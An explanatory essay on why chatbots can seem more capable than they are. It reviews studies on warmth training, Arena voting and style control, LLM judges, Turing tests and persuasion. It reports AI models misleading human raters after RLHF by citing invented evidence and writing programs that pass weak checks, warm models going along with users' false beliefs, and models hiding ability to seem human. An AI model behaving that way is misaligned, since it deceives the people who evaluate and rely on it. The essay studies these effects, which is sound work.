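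The same experiments also show that post-training can do more than this. Before post-training, SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion weights, reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K, even with programs several gigabytes long. Afterwards it reached 82.8%. Post-training also made good performance much easier to get, since a program of about 10,000 bits then brought the model close to its best score. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training.

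The hypothesis seems roughly right for the light post-training that Zhou and Lin studied, but too strong for a model like SmolLM3, whose post-training raised the best score anyone could get from it. Knowing that only a chatbot's post-training has changed therefore isn't enough to tell whether the new version can do more.

### Models trained to be warm

The experiment closest to the dispute about personality changed a model's warmth while trying to keep everything else the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher started with 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, covering factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and other requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's answers in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's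 feelings. They instructed it to preserve the meaning and the facts, and compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals.

The researchers retrained five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from a Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They measured warmth with a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than words such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

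The researchers then gave each model and its warm version four sets of questions with known answers. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher on all four:

| Questions | Average increase in errors |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 points |
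| Trivia | 4.9 points |

After adjusting for the model and the task, the researchers put the average increase in error rate at 7.43 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any average in the table, so 7.43 is the safer figure for an ordinary question. This is still a large increase, as errors rose by about 60% on average relative to the original models' error rates.

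The effect was stronger when users wrote about their feelings. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, but shrank to 5.24 when they expressed admiration for the chatbot. When users said they believed a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The Oxford Internet Institute's web page of the same title (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one began by calling coughing "an interesting response".

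Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but after adjusting for length, the increase in errors was still 6.99 points.

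The scores on GSM8K and MMLU suggest that most of the warm models had kept their general knowledge and reasoning but used them less well in conversation. If capability means the best performance that can be elicited from a model, they were as capable as before, but a person asking one of them about a sick relative would get more wrong answers than from the original model.

In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the five models (GPT-4o, a Llama with 70 billion weights and a Qwen with 32 billion) on the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. After this "cold" training, changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. GPT-4o and Qwen stayed close to their original accuracy, and Llama improved slightly. If retraining on those conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have lost accuracy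 too.

The researchers also used the system prompt to ask the same three models to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy fell too, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), had tested cold training on only two models. The journal version was somewhat more cautious, with "makes" in the title changed to "can", but the main estimate of 7.43 points stayed the same.

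### A challenge to the warmth result

Curt, direct answers might protect accuracy, so training a model on cold rewrites could hide damage that the retraining would otherwise have done. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, therefore trained models on ChatGPT's original answers and compared the result with training on warm versions of the same answers. They used three models of about 8 billion weights and 15,870 conversations, nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used.

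Their results on the kinds of questions that both teams used, in percentages of correct answers, were:

| Model and questions | Before retraining | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama, misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama, medical | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen, trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen, misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen, medical | 66 | 63 | 62 |
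| DeepSeek, trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek, misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek, medical | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Scores fell by an average of about 6 points across the nine rows, whether or not the answers were warm. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long, rambling conversations and short test questions. A model trained on one gets worse at the other, much as Gudibande's copies did.

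This is a serious objection, but differences between the two experiments could explain why they disagree. Shi and colleagues used ten times as much training data, which may have caused enough general damage to hide a smaller effect of warmth. They also tested only small models, and the one model that lost general knowledge in Ibrahim's experiment was the smallest. Their medical and misconception tests were multiple choice, while Ibrahim's models had to write out their answers. Since most of Ibrahim's warm models did fine on multiple choice, such tests might miss the problem. Shi's models wrote free answers only on the third test, trivia. There the warm versions of Llama and Qwen scored 4 points worse than the versions trained on the original answers, but the warm version of DeepSeek scored 9 points better.

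Shi and colleagues also trained models to adapt their tone to the request: direct for mathematics, firm when a user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. They did this once with the ChatGPT conversations and once with a smaller set of 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests, each time training a uniformly warm version for comparison. One of their tests checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. All three models did worse on this test with uniform warmth than with an adapted tone, whichever set of examples they had trained on. With the smaller set, Llama scored 27% when uniformly warm and 42% when it adapted. These results suggest that training a model to be warm about everything is a poor approach, but they don't prove that warmth lowered the scores, because the adapted versions had also practised being firm with mistaken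 users.

For small models, nobody yet knows how much of the lost accuracy comes from warmth and how much from retraining itself. For larger models, Ibrahim's cold models are decent evidence that warmth itself caused the loss. A better experiment would train large models on either the original, warm or cold versions of the same answers, then test their free-form replies to users who are sad or mistaken.

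### Training that makes errors convincing

In the warmth experiments, the training data specified how the models should sound. Training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead rewards whatever the raters approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied its effects in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs. People had only a few minutes to judge each answer, conditions similar to those in which many raters work.

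After the training, the judges approved of more answers, but the models weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. On the reading task, the models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that the judges wrote to check them.

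Nobody had asked the model to deceive, but in the time they had, the judges could not tell a correct answer from a well-defended wrong one. This is worse than a failure to improve, because raters are less able to notice the new model's mistakes than they were the old one's. Someone who sincerely reported that the new model seemed smarter would still be wrong about its ability.

However, the judges had limited time, so Wen and colleagues' result applies where answers are hard to check and people have to hurry. The model would gain much less from making its programs look right if judges could run a full set of tests on each one.

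### Asking for one trait and getting others

Users and companies also change a chatbot's style with a few words in a prompt, such as "be concise" or "be friendly". In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied how such instructions affect other traits. They gave three models real opening messages from users, along with prompts such as "Please be concise in your response" for 12 traits that researchers commonly ask for. Another model compared each answer with one written without the style instruction and judged which showed more of a given trait. If the instruction had no effect on that trait, the styled answer should win half the time.

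Answers written to be concise seemed more expert than the plain ones only 25.6% of the time, and more helpful only 23.2% of the time. Asking for efficiency had a similar but weaker effect. Asking a model to sound like an expert made its answers longer. Length probably explains part of these differences, since a short answer has less room to display knowledge or offer help.

The researchers tried to fix the side effects by asking for both traits. With Llama, this raised the win rate for expertise from 28% to 71% but lowered the win rate for concision from 81% to 48%, no better than the unstyled answers. However, when they asked Qwen to be both polite and efficient, its answers scored higher on both traits than when they asked only for politeness.

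Cho and colleagues used a small language model to judge how expert an answer seems. A concise answer may be judged less expert than a long one even if it contains the same correct facts. Unlike the warmth experiments, this result shows that a chatbot can appear to gain or lose expertise because of a single word in its instructions, with no change to its weights. A company that lets its model write longer answers may get credit for knowledge the model already had.

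### Why accuracy doesn't always suffer

These experiments show that a model's manner can become more attractive while its accuracy stays flat or falls. But some found the opposite, and the effect of a friendlier tone depends on the model and the task. When Shi and colleagues gave a small Llama a long prompt asking for warmth, its score on the math test GSM8K rose from 39% to 65%. They suspect that the detailed instructions also led it to reason more carefully. The same prompt halved the Llama's score on a test of medical reasoning and lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on trivia from 73% to 62%.

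The designs also limit what anyone can infer about commercial chatbots. To isolate the effect of tone, Ibrahim and colleagues changed the tone of the training answers and asked the rewriter to keep the content the same, so the model had little chance to learn anything else. A company preparing a new release can also train the model on tasks with checkable answers, which may add far more accuracy than a change of tone removes. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated methods than theirs and suggest remedies, such as rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on the replies of skilled therapists, who have practice in disagreeing kindly.

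Most of the models were also small or are now old. Gudibande's copies date from 2023, and the strongest model Ibrahim and colleagues retrained was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A newer model might keep its accuracy more easily when its developer changes its tone, or it might make its errors more persuasive, and nobody can tell which from how pleasant it is to talk to.

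## Votes by people who compare answers

Someone who thinks a new chatbot is smarter than the last one may be reacting to its manner, to the few questions they asked, or to the company's announcement. The website Arena addresses the last two by collecting votes from many people and hiding the chatbots' names. A visitor types any request, two chatbots answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena. Companies quote its ratings when they release a model, and betting markets have used its rankings to settle bets.

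Even when the chatbots' names are hidden, voters can still be swayed by how long, tidy and friendly each answer is. The site's organisers have tried to adjust for this.

### From votes to ratings

Counting each chatbot's wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the **Bradley–Terry model**, the formula that developers use to fit reward models, with a strength β for each chatbot in place of a score for each answer:

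P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

A program searches for the strengths that make the votes people cast most probable. On the usual chess-style scale, one unit of β equals about 174 points. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 200 means 76%.

A rating describes how often a chatbot beats the others on the site, given the site's visitors and their requests. Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 50 points to every chatbot's rating would leave them unchanged. A rating of 1400 therefore doesn't stand for any fixed amount of ability.

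### Holding style equal

In August 2024, the organisers asked why GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than its reputation among users suggested. They answered in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a blog post named after one of the features they suspected. (LMSYS was the research group behind the site.) They added four terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

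The four z's measure how much longer A's answer is than B's and how many more lists, headings and bold phrases it contains. Each γ is the weight of one of these features in voters' choices. Each z is the relative difference (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), rescaled, where f is the length or the number of lists, headings or bold phrases. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens than between answers of 520 and 500. The program can estimate the weights because a chatbot writes more than its opponent in some votes and less in others.

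An invented example shows what the extra terms do. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 64% of votes, so the ordinary formula puts it 0.575 units, or 100 points, ahead. A also writes longer answers with more formatting:

| Feature | A's advantage (z) | Weight (γ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Lists | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Headings | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bold text | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

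Style accounts for 0.37 of the 0.575 units. The remaining 0.205 units equal about 36 points, so the formula predicts that A would win only 55% of votes if both chatbots wrote answers of the same length and layout.

LMSYS estimated how much the style of an answer affects votes, and found weights of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong chatbots, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while the same advantage in any of the other three raises it by less than one point. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

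These small effects reordered the ranking because many chatbots had similar ratings. The table gives some ranks before and after the adjustment, for all requests and for a set of harder ones. Chatbots can share a rank.

| Model | All requests | Harder requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
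| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell a long way, which fits the suspicion that they won some of their votes through presentation. But the top model kept its place, so style didn't determine the whole ranking.

The organisers warned that their analysis was observational. They compared votes for answers that already differed in length, and didn't lengthen any answers to test the effect. If longer answers also tend to be better, the weight for length includes some of the effect of quality.

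### Llama 4 Maverick

Eight months later, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In the announcement, which Willison copied to his blog, Meta said that "an experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put it second. But Meta had not released that version, and people who tried the released model elsewhere noticed a marked difference, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

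LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers people had compared. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised "to optimize for human preference". The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the site.

The released Maverick did fairly well by other measures, scoring above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an average of seven standard tests by the company Artificial Analysis. Ranks also exaggerate differences, since neighbouring models often have nearly equal ratings. Even so, a fall from 2nd to 32nd suggests that a company can gain a lot on this leaderboard by training a version of its model for it.

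Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the experimental version only from 2nd to 5th. Either voters liked something about its manner that the four style terms didn't measure, or it gave better answers in other ways. Meta's head of generative AI blamed the mixed reports about Llama 4 on early problems at the services that ran it and denied training on test questions. Outsiders can't learn from either statement what Meta had done to the experimental version, so they can't tell how much of the gap came from its manner.

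### Emoji and enthusiasm

Arena later extended the calculation to cover some of what the four terms did not measure. It counted emoji and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, grade the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. After this adjustment, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Voters favoured enthusiastic answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They lost narrowly to very negative answers, perhaps because some visitors had asked for abuse, such as "Roast me".

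This is the most direct evidence from votes for Ruthenis's claim that personality can win people over. But his example was an update of Claude that he guessed people loved for its manner, and the manner of Claude's next version seems to have lost it votes on Arena. People who talk to a chatbot every day may enjoy a calm tone even if it loses to an excited one in a single comparison.

The win rates don't prove that a cheerful tone caused the wins, because the better chatbots may also have been the more cheerful ones. Arena gave the same warning about its adjusted ranking. It also reported that a positive tone still had a strong effect after Arena dropped the formatting terms from the calculation. But dropping them makes the evidence weaker, because the measured effect of tone can then include the effect of any formatting that goes with it.

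Arena now publishes its rankings for text, images as input, web search and documents both with and without style control. It has also corrected for biases unrelated to the answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that, since March 2026, the site has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-chatbot conversations into comparisons. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and chatbots from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to its ranking formula.

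In June 2026, Arena opened a separate ranking for agents, which are chatbots that carry out longer tasks with tools. It ranks them using signs such as whether people download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again. These signs can still reflect charm, but someone who has to use a file has more reason to notice errors in it.

### Trying many versions in private

Meta could choose its experimental Maverick from many versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before Llama 4's release. Companies could test several versions without publishing the weaker scores. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and disclosed this.

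Picking the best of many scores can mislead even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck and the highest probably contains a lot. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company gained about 100 points by testing 20 versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objected that the size of this gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed between scores. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in.

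A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good versions should score about 14 points too high, or a little over two standard errors. To gain 100 points by picking the best of 20 versions, a company would need scores with a standard deviation of more than 50 points, which is more than luck alone produces after thousands of votes.

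However, real versions also differ in style. A company could submit a terse version, a chatty one and one full of emoji, then release whichever won the most votes. New votes wouldn't remove that advantage, because voters would still prefer that style. Arena argued that any sizeable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements", but Arena was counting whatever wins votes as an improvement, which is the point in dispute. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response to the paper didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

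Companies may also learn what voters like from the votes themselves. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test called Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this test uses 500 fixed questions and a machine judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would have gained as much with human voters. The objection is fair, but the experiment does show that training on the site's requests can raise a model's win rate on similar ones.

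Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena instead promised to label a model's score provisional until it received 2,000 new votes after release, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. This guards against lucky scores, but a company can still choose its most charming version. LMArena's September 2025 policy also restricts the leaderboard to generally available models, which should prevent the simplest kind of repeat of the Maverick case.

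### Whether people notice errors

Arena's data can show that voters like long, cheerful answers, but not how often they choose wrong ones, because nobody has checked all the answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors themselves. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and corrected the results by hand. Some answers were right, some contained minor or major factual errors, and others had the spelling or grammar of someone still learning English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words.

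The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and two language models. They compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned their choices into ratings on the same scale as Arena's:

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
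| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| No factual errors but bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The major errors were obvious. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Yet the crowdworkers' ratings imply that they would choose a long answer with several such errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time. They would still choose it over a correct answer of the same length about 41% of the time.

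The graduates did much better and rated the long wrong answers well below the short correct ones. GPT-4 also penalised factual errors, but it penalised bad grammar more.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 better at judging accuracy but didn't significantly help the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers probably hadn't noticed the errors. If they had noticed them and forgiven them for the sake of a fuller answer, a separate question about accuracy should have helped.

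These results may understate how well Arena's voters judge answers. The crowdworkers were paid to judge answers to other people's questions, whereas Arena's visitors ask their own and sometimes know the subject. The graduates' ratings are also imprecise because they made only 200 comparisons. But the crowdworkers who rated Gudibande's imitation models highly made the same kind of mistake, so the problem isn't unique to this experiment.

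### Machines as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers ask a language model to choose the better answer. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested how such judges react to different faults. They took the answers of a model that had done well on Arena-Hard, changed all of them in one particular way and measured how much of its score the model lost:

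| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A developer who relied on this judge would treat sarcasm as a severe flaw and false statements as a minor one, although most people would rather have a rude answer than a wrong one. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the sarcastic rewrite affected the whole answer and the factual change affected only one point in it. Extreme shortening may also have removed useful explanation, although the researchers told the rewriting model to keep every factual claim.

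The researchers also asked four judges to grade style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall verdict. Style grades correlated almost perfectly with the overall verdict (0.999), compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdict, because a judge that already likes an answer may give it a high grade for style.

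*BiasScope* (2026) lists more biases of this kind, including a tendency to prefer answers that look precise over simpler correct ones, even when the precise details are wrong.

Newer judges still have this problem, but they vary a great deal. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had a language model write 15 variants of each. Some variants kept the content but sounded grander or more confident. Others lost their substance, or gained a logical flaw or useful detail. Human checkers agreed that about 93% of the restyled ideas they examined had kept their scientific content.

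The researchers then measured how often a judge scored the stronger idea above the weaker one. Four general-purpose models did so in 50% of cases on average, and in 55% when the weaker idea was also packaged more persuasively. A tie counted as a failure, so 50% is not the chance level. Results varied widely between models. When judging without background literature, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored the stronger idea above a well-packaged weak one 94% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 1% of the time.

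Telling the judges to think about style before scoring hardly helped. Ji and colleagues had more success when they trained a second model to describe each idea's style and warn the judge not to reward it. With these warnings, the general-purpose judges preferred the stronger idea over a weak one that was presented well 90% of the time. Judges given such warnings could also be useful for comparing chatbots, but the researchers tested them only on research ideas, and most were small or medium-sized models.

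### Whose preferences the average reflects

A rating also averages over people who want different things. A programmer may want three lines of code, while a novelist wants a page of suggestions. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 people who each had at least 25 votes in an early collection from the site. They calculated a chatbot ranking for each person and compared it with the overall ranking.

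With the Bradley–Terry formula, the average correlation was 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The researchers concluded that most users can learn almost nothing from the overall ranking about which chatbot they would prefer. But the average correlation was 0.43 when they used the Elo method, which adjusts the ratings slightly after every vote.

The same people cast the same votes in both calculations, so their tastes can't explain the difference between 0.04 and 0.43. The more likely cause is too few votes. The average person had asked 59 questions, and there were 20 chatbots, so each chatbot appeared about six times. A chatbot that happened to win all six would go to the top of that person's Bradley–Terry ranking. Even people with identical tastes would get quite different rankings from so little data.

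The researchers have better evidence that tastes really differ. They could predict a person's ratings from the topics and writing style of that person's questions more accurately than by assuming that everyone matched the average. The error was 35% smaller for Elo ratings and 12% smaller for Bradley–Terry. But they tested this on only 18 people and chose the prediction model's settings using the same 18, which probably makes the predictions look more accurate than they are. A simple check would be to split each person's votes in half and see whether the two halves give similar rankings.

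If tastes differ, a new version can rise on the leaderboard by pleasing people who ask casual questions, while someone who uses it for technical work notices no improvement. Style control doesn't correct for this, because it applies the same weights to every voter.

### The case for votes

A reasonable defence of votes is that, on the conversational-skill view, people who prefer the clearer of two correct answers are not making a mistake. Even the preference for long answers in Wu and Aji's experiment was partly sensible, because a correct 100-word answer usually contains more advice than a correct 50-word one.

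For the same reason, style control can remove too much. LMSYS gave the example of a chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better, but the formula attributes some of that improvement to length. In the invented example above, length accounted for 0.30 units of chatbot A's lead. If half of that came from useful content, A's fair lead would be about 62 points instead of 36. A rating based purely on substance could be higher or lower than the adjusted one, because the adjustment also fails to account for flattery and false confidence.

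Another advantage of votes over most tests is that visitors keep bringing new requests, so a developer can't simply have the model memorise the answers. The requests also cover things people want from a chatbot, including many with no single right answer. Singh and colleagues acknowledged this strength while criticising how the site worked.

Human votes also agree, but only moderately, with tests that have known answers. Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models and found that Arena's ratings correlated at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two collections of such tests. Arena-Hard, which uses a machine judge, correlated with them at 0.40 and 0.51. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but if voters responded only to charm, Arena's ratings would probably not have matched the tests this well.

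An experiment could settle much of the argument about length. Arena could take one chatbot's answers, randomly show voters either the original or a longer version with the same content, and count how many more votes the longer versions won. This would separate the effect of length from the effect of the quality that often comes with it. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

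## Tests of passing as human and of changing minds

Visitors to Arena say which of two answers they prefer. Two other kinds of experiment measure the effect of a conversation rather than preferences. In the first, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. In the second, researchers record someone's opinion before and after a chatbot argues with them.

### The imitation game

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game, now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, who both claim to be the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person. Turing thought a machine would need to imitate people on almost any subject to pass. Some critics have called the test too easy because people readily see a mind in a simple program,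 and others have called it too hard because the machine has to lie while the person only has to be honest.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would make the right identification no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was separate from the test, though people sometimes treat it as the pass mark. With two witnesses, one human and one machine, guessing is right 50% of the time, so a machine that interrogators choose as the human half the time is indistinguishable from a person in that setting.

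In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version of the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the human and gave a reason. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

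All the language models received the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with useful background such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B also received a persona: an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The fourth machine was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. These are the percentages of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human:

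| Machine | With the persona | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the model's weights. With the persona, interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance. Llama's results were less consistent, at 65% with Prolific workers and 45% with undergraduates.

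The study included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were trying. If they had been guessing, ELIZA would also have won about half its games. But without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4.5 is clearly the more capable system, so the score must depend heavily on something other than general ability.

The interrogators' behaviour helps explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the witness's language, such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed, though some said they could "just tell".

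One interrogator in a Turing test chose a witness as the human because an error made it seem more human. A model can reveal that it is a machine by answering a hard question correctly, so it may have to hide an ability to score well. The test is therefore a poor guide to whether a new chatbot is smarter, which is a reason to be careful with forecasting questions that require a machine to pass it.

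### Disguise or skill

The persona can't have improved GPT-4.5's mathematics, so it probably helped by disguising the model's usual manner. But staying in character while a stranger asks unexpected questions might also be difficult. If so, weaker models should gain less from the same instructions.

An earlier experiment suggests that they gain nearly as much. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each interrogator question one witness and say whether it was human. They gave GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 the same persona, a terse young person who made spelling mistakes and didn't know too much, especially about languages and maths. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games and GPT-3.5 in 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. Real people scored 67% and ELIZA 22%. Each kind of witness played only about 100 games, so the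 experiment could have missed a real gap of up to about 18 points between the two models.

The newer results suggest that models differ in how well they use a persona. GPT-4.5 and Llama had almost the same success without one, but the persona added 37 points for GPT-4.5 and only 18 for Llama. A rough calculation from the number of games suggests that chance would produce a difference this large about one time in a hundred. Jones and Bergen also mention three-party tests by other researchers in which interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time, although those models may have had worse prompts.

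Jones and Bergen didn't give GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 the persona in the three-party game, which would have been a more direct check. They cite a 77% result for GPT-4o with a persona, but it can't be compared with the 21% in the table because it comes from the two-party version, where an interrogator can call every witness human.

Both explanations are therefore partly right. Following a character description for five minutes is a skill that ELIZA lacked and GPT-3.5 already had to some degree. GPT-4.5 seems better at it than Llama. But the similar scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest that the skill doesn't improve much just because a model gets better at other things.

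Whether the persona made GPT-4.5 more capable depends on how capability is defined. On the best-elicitation view, the model could pass as human before anyone wrote the prompt, but on the ordinary-use view, it would have been less convincing for a person who simply asked it to pass. The researchers also helped by testing five prompts with seven models beforehand and keeping the combinations that performed best. Bergen remarked in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A later model that came up with a convincing character when given only the goal would have gained an ability that GPT-4.5 didn't show.

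### Repetitions in 2026

Because five minutes is a short time to identify a machine, the researchers repeated the experiment with 205 new participants, who had to talk for the full 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that interrogators still couldn't reliably identify either language model. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA.

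All these participants came from Prolific, so the fairest comparison is with the Prolific half of the first experiment, where GPT-4.5 won 76% and Llama 65%. Longer games may explain why both models' figures are lower in this experiment. But GPT-5 beat Llama by only 3 points, while the older GPT-4.5 had beaten it by 11, so there is no sign that the newer model was better at passing as human.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes another team's test of the game in Finnish, where they expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges identified the witnesses correctly in 17 of 36 games, incorrectly in 16, and couldn't decide in 3. That is what guessing would produce, but with so few games the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere between about a third and two-thirds.

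Models did less well in other versions of the test. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which each participant judged the others and was judged by them. People sometimes mistook models for humans, but human writing was still partly recognisable. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken conversation, human judges were right 73% of the time. So far the persona has succeeded only in typed conversation, where a few spelling mistakes and some slang help a lot.

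### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A Turing test measures a judge's belief about the chatbot. Persuasion experiments are a better test of conversation as a skill because they measure whether a chatbot changes what people believe about something else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

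Chatting with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained.

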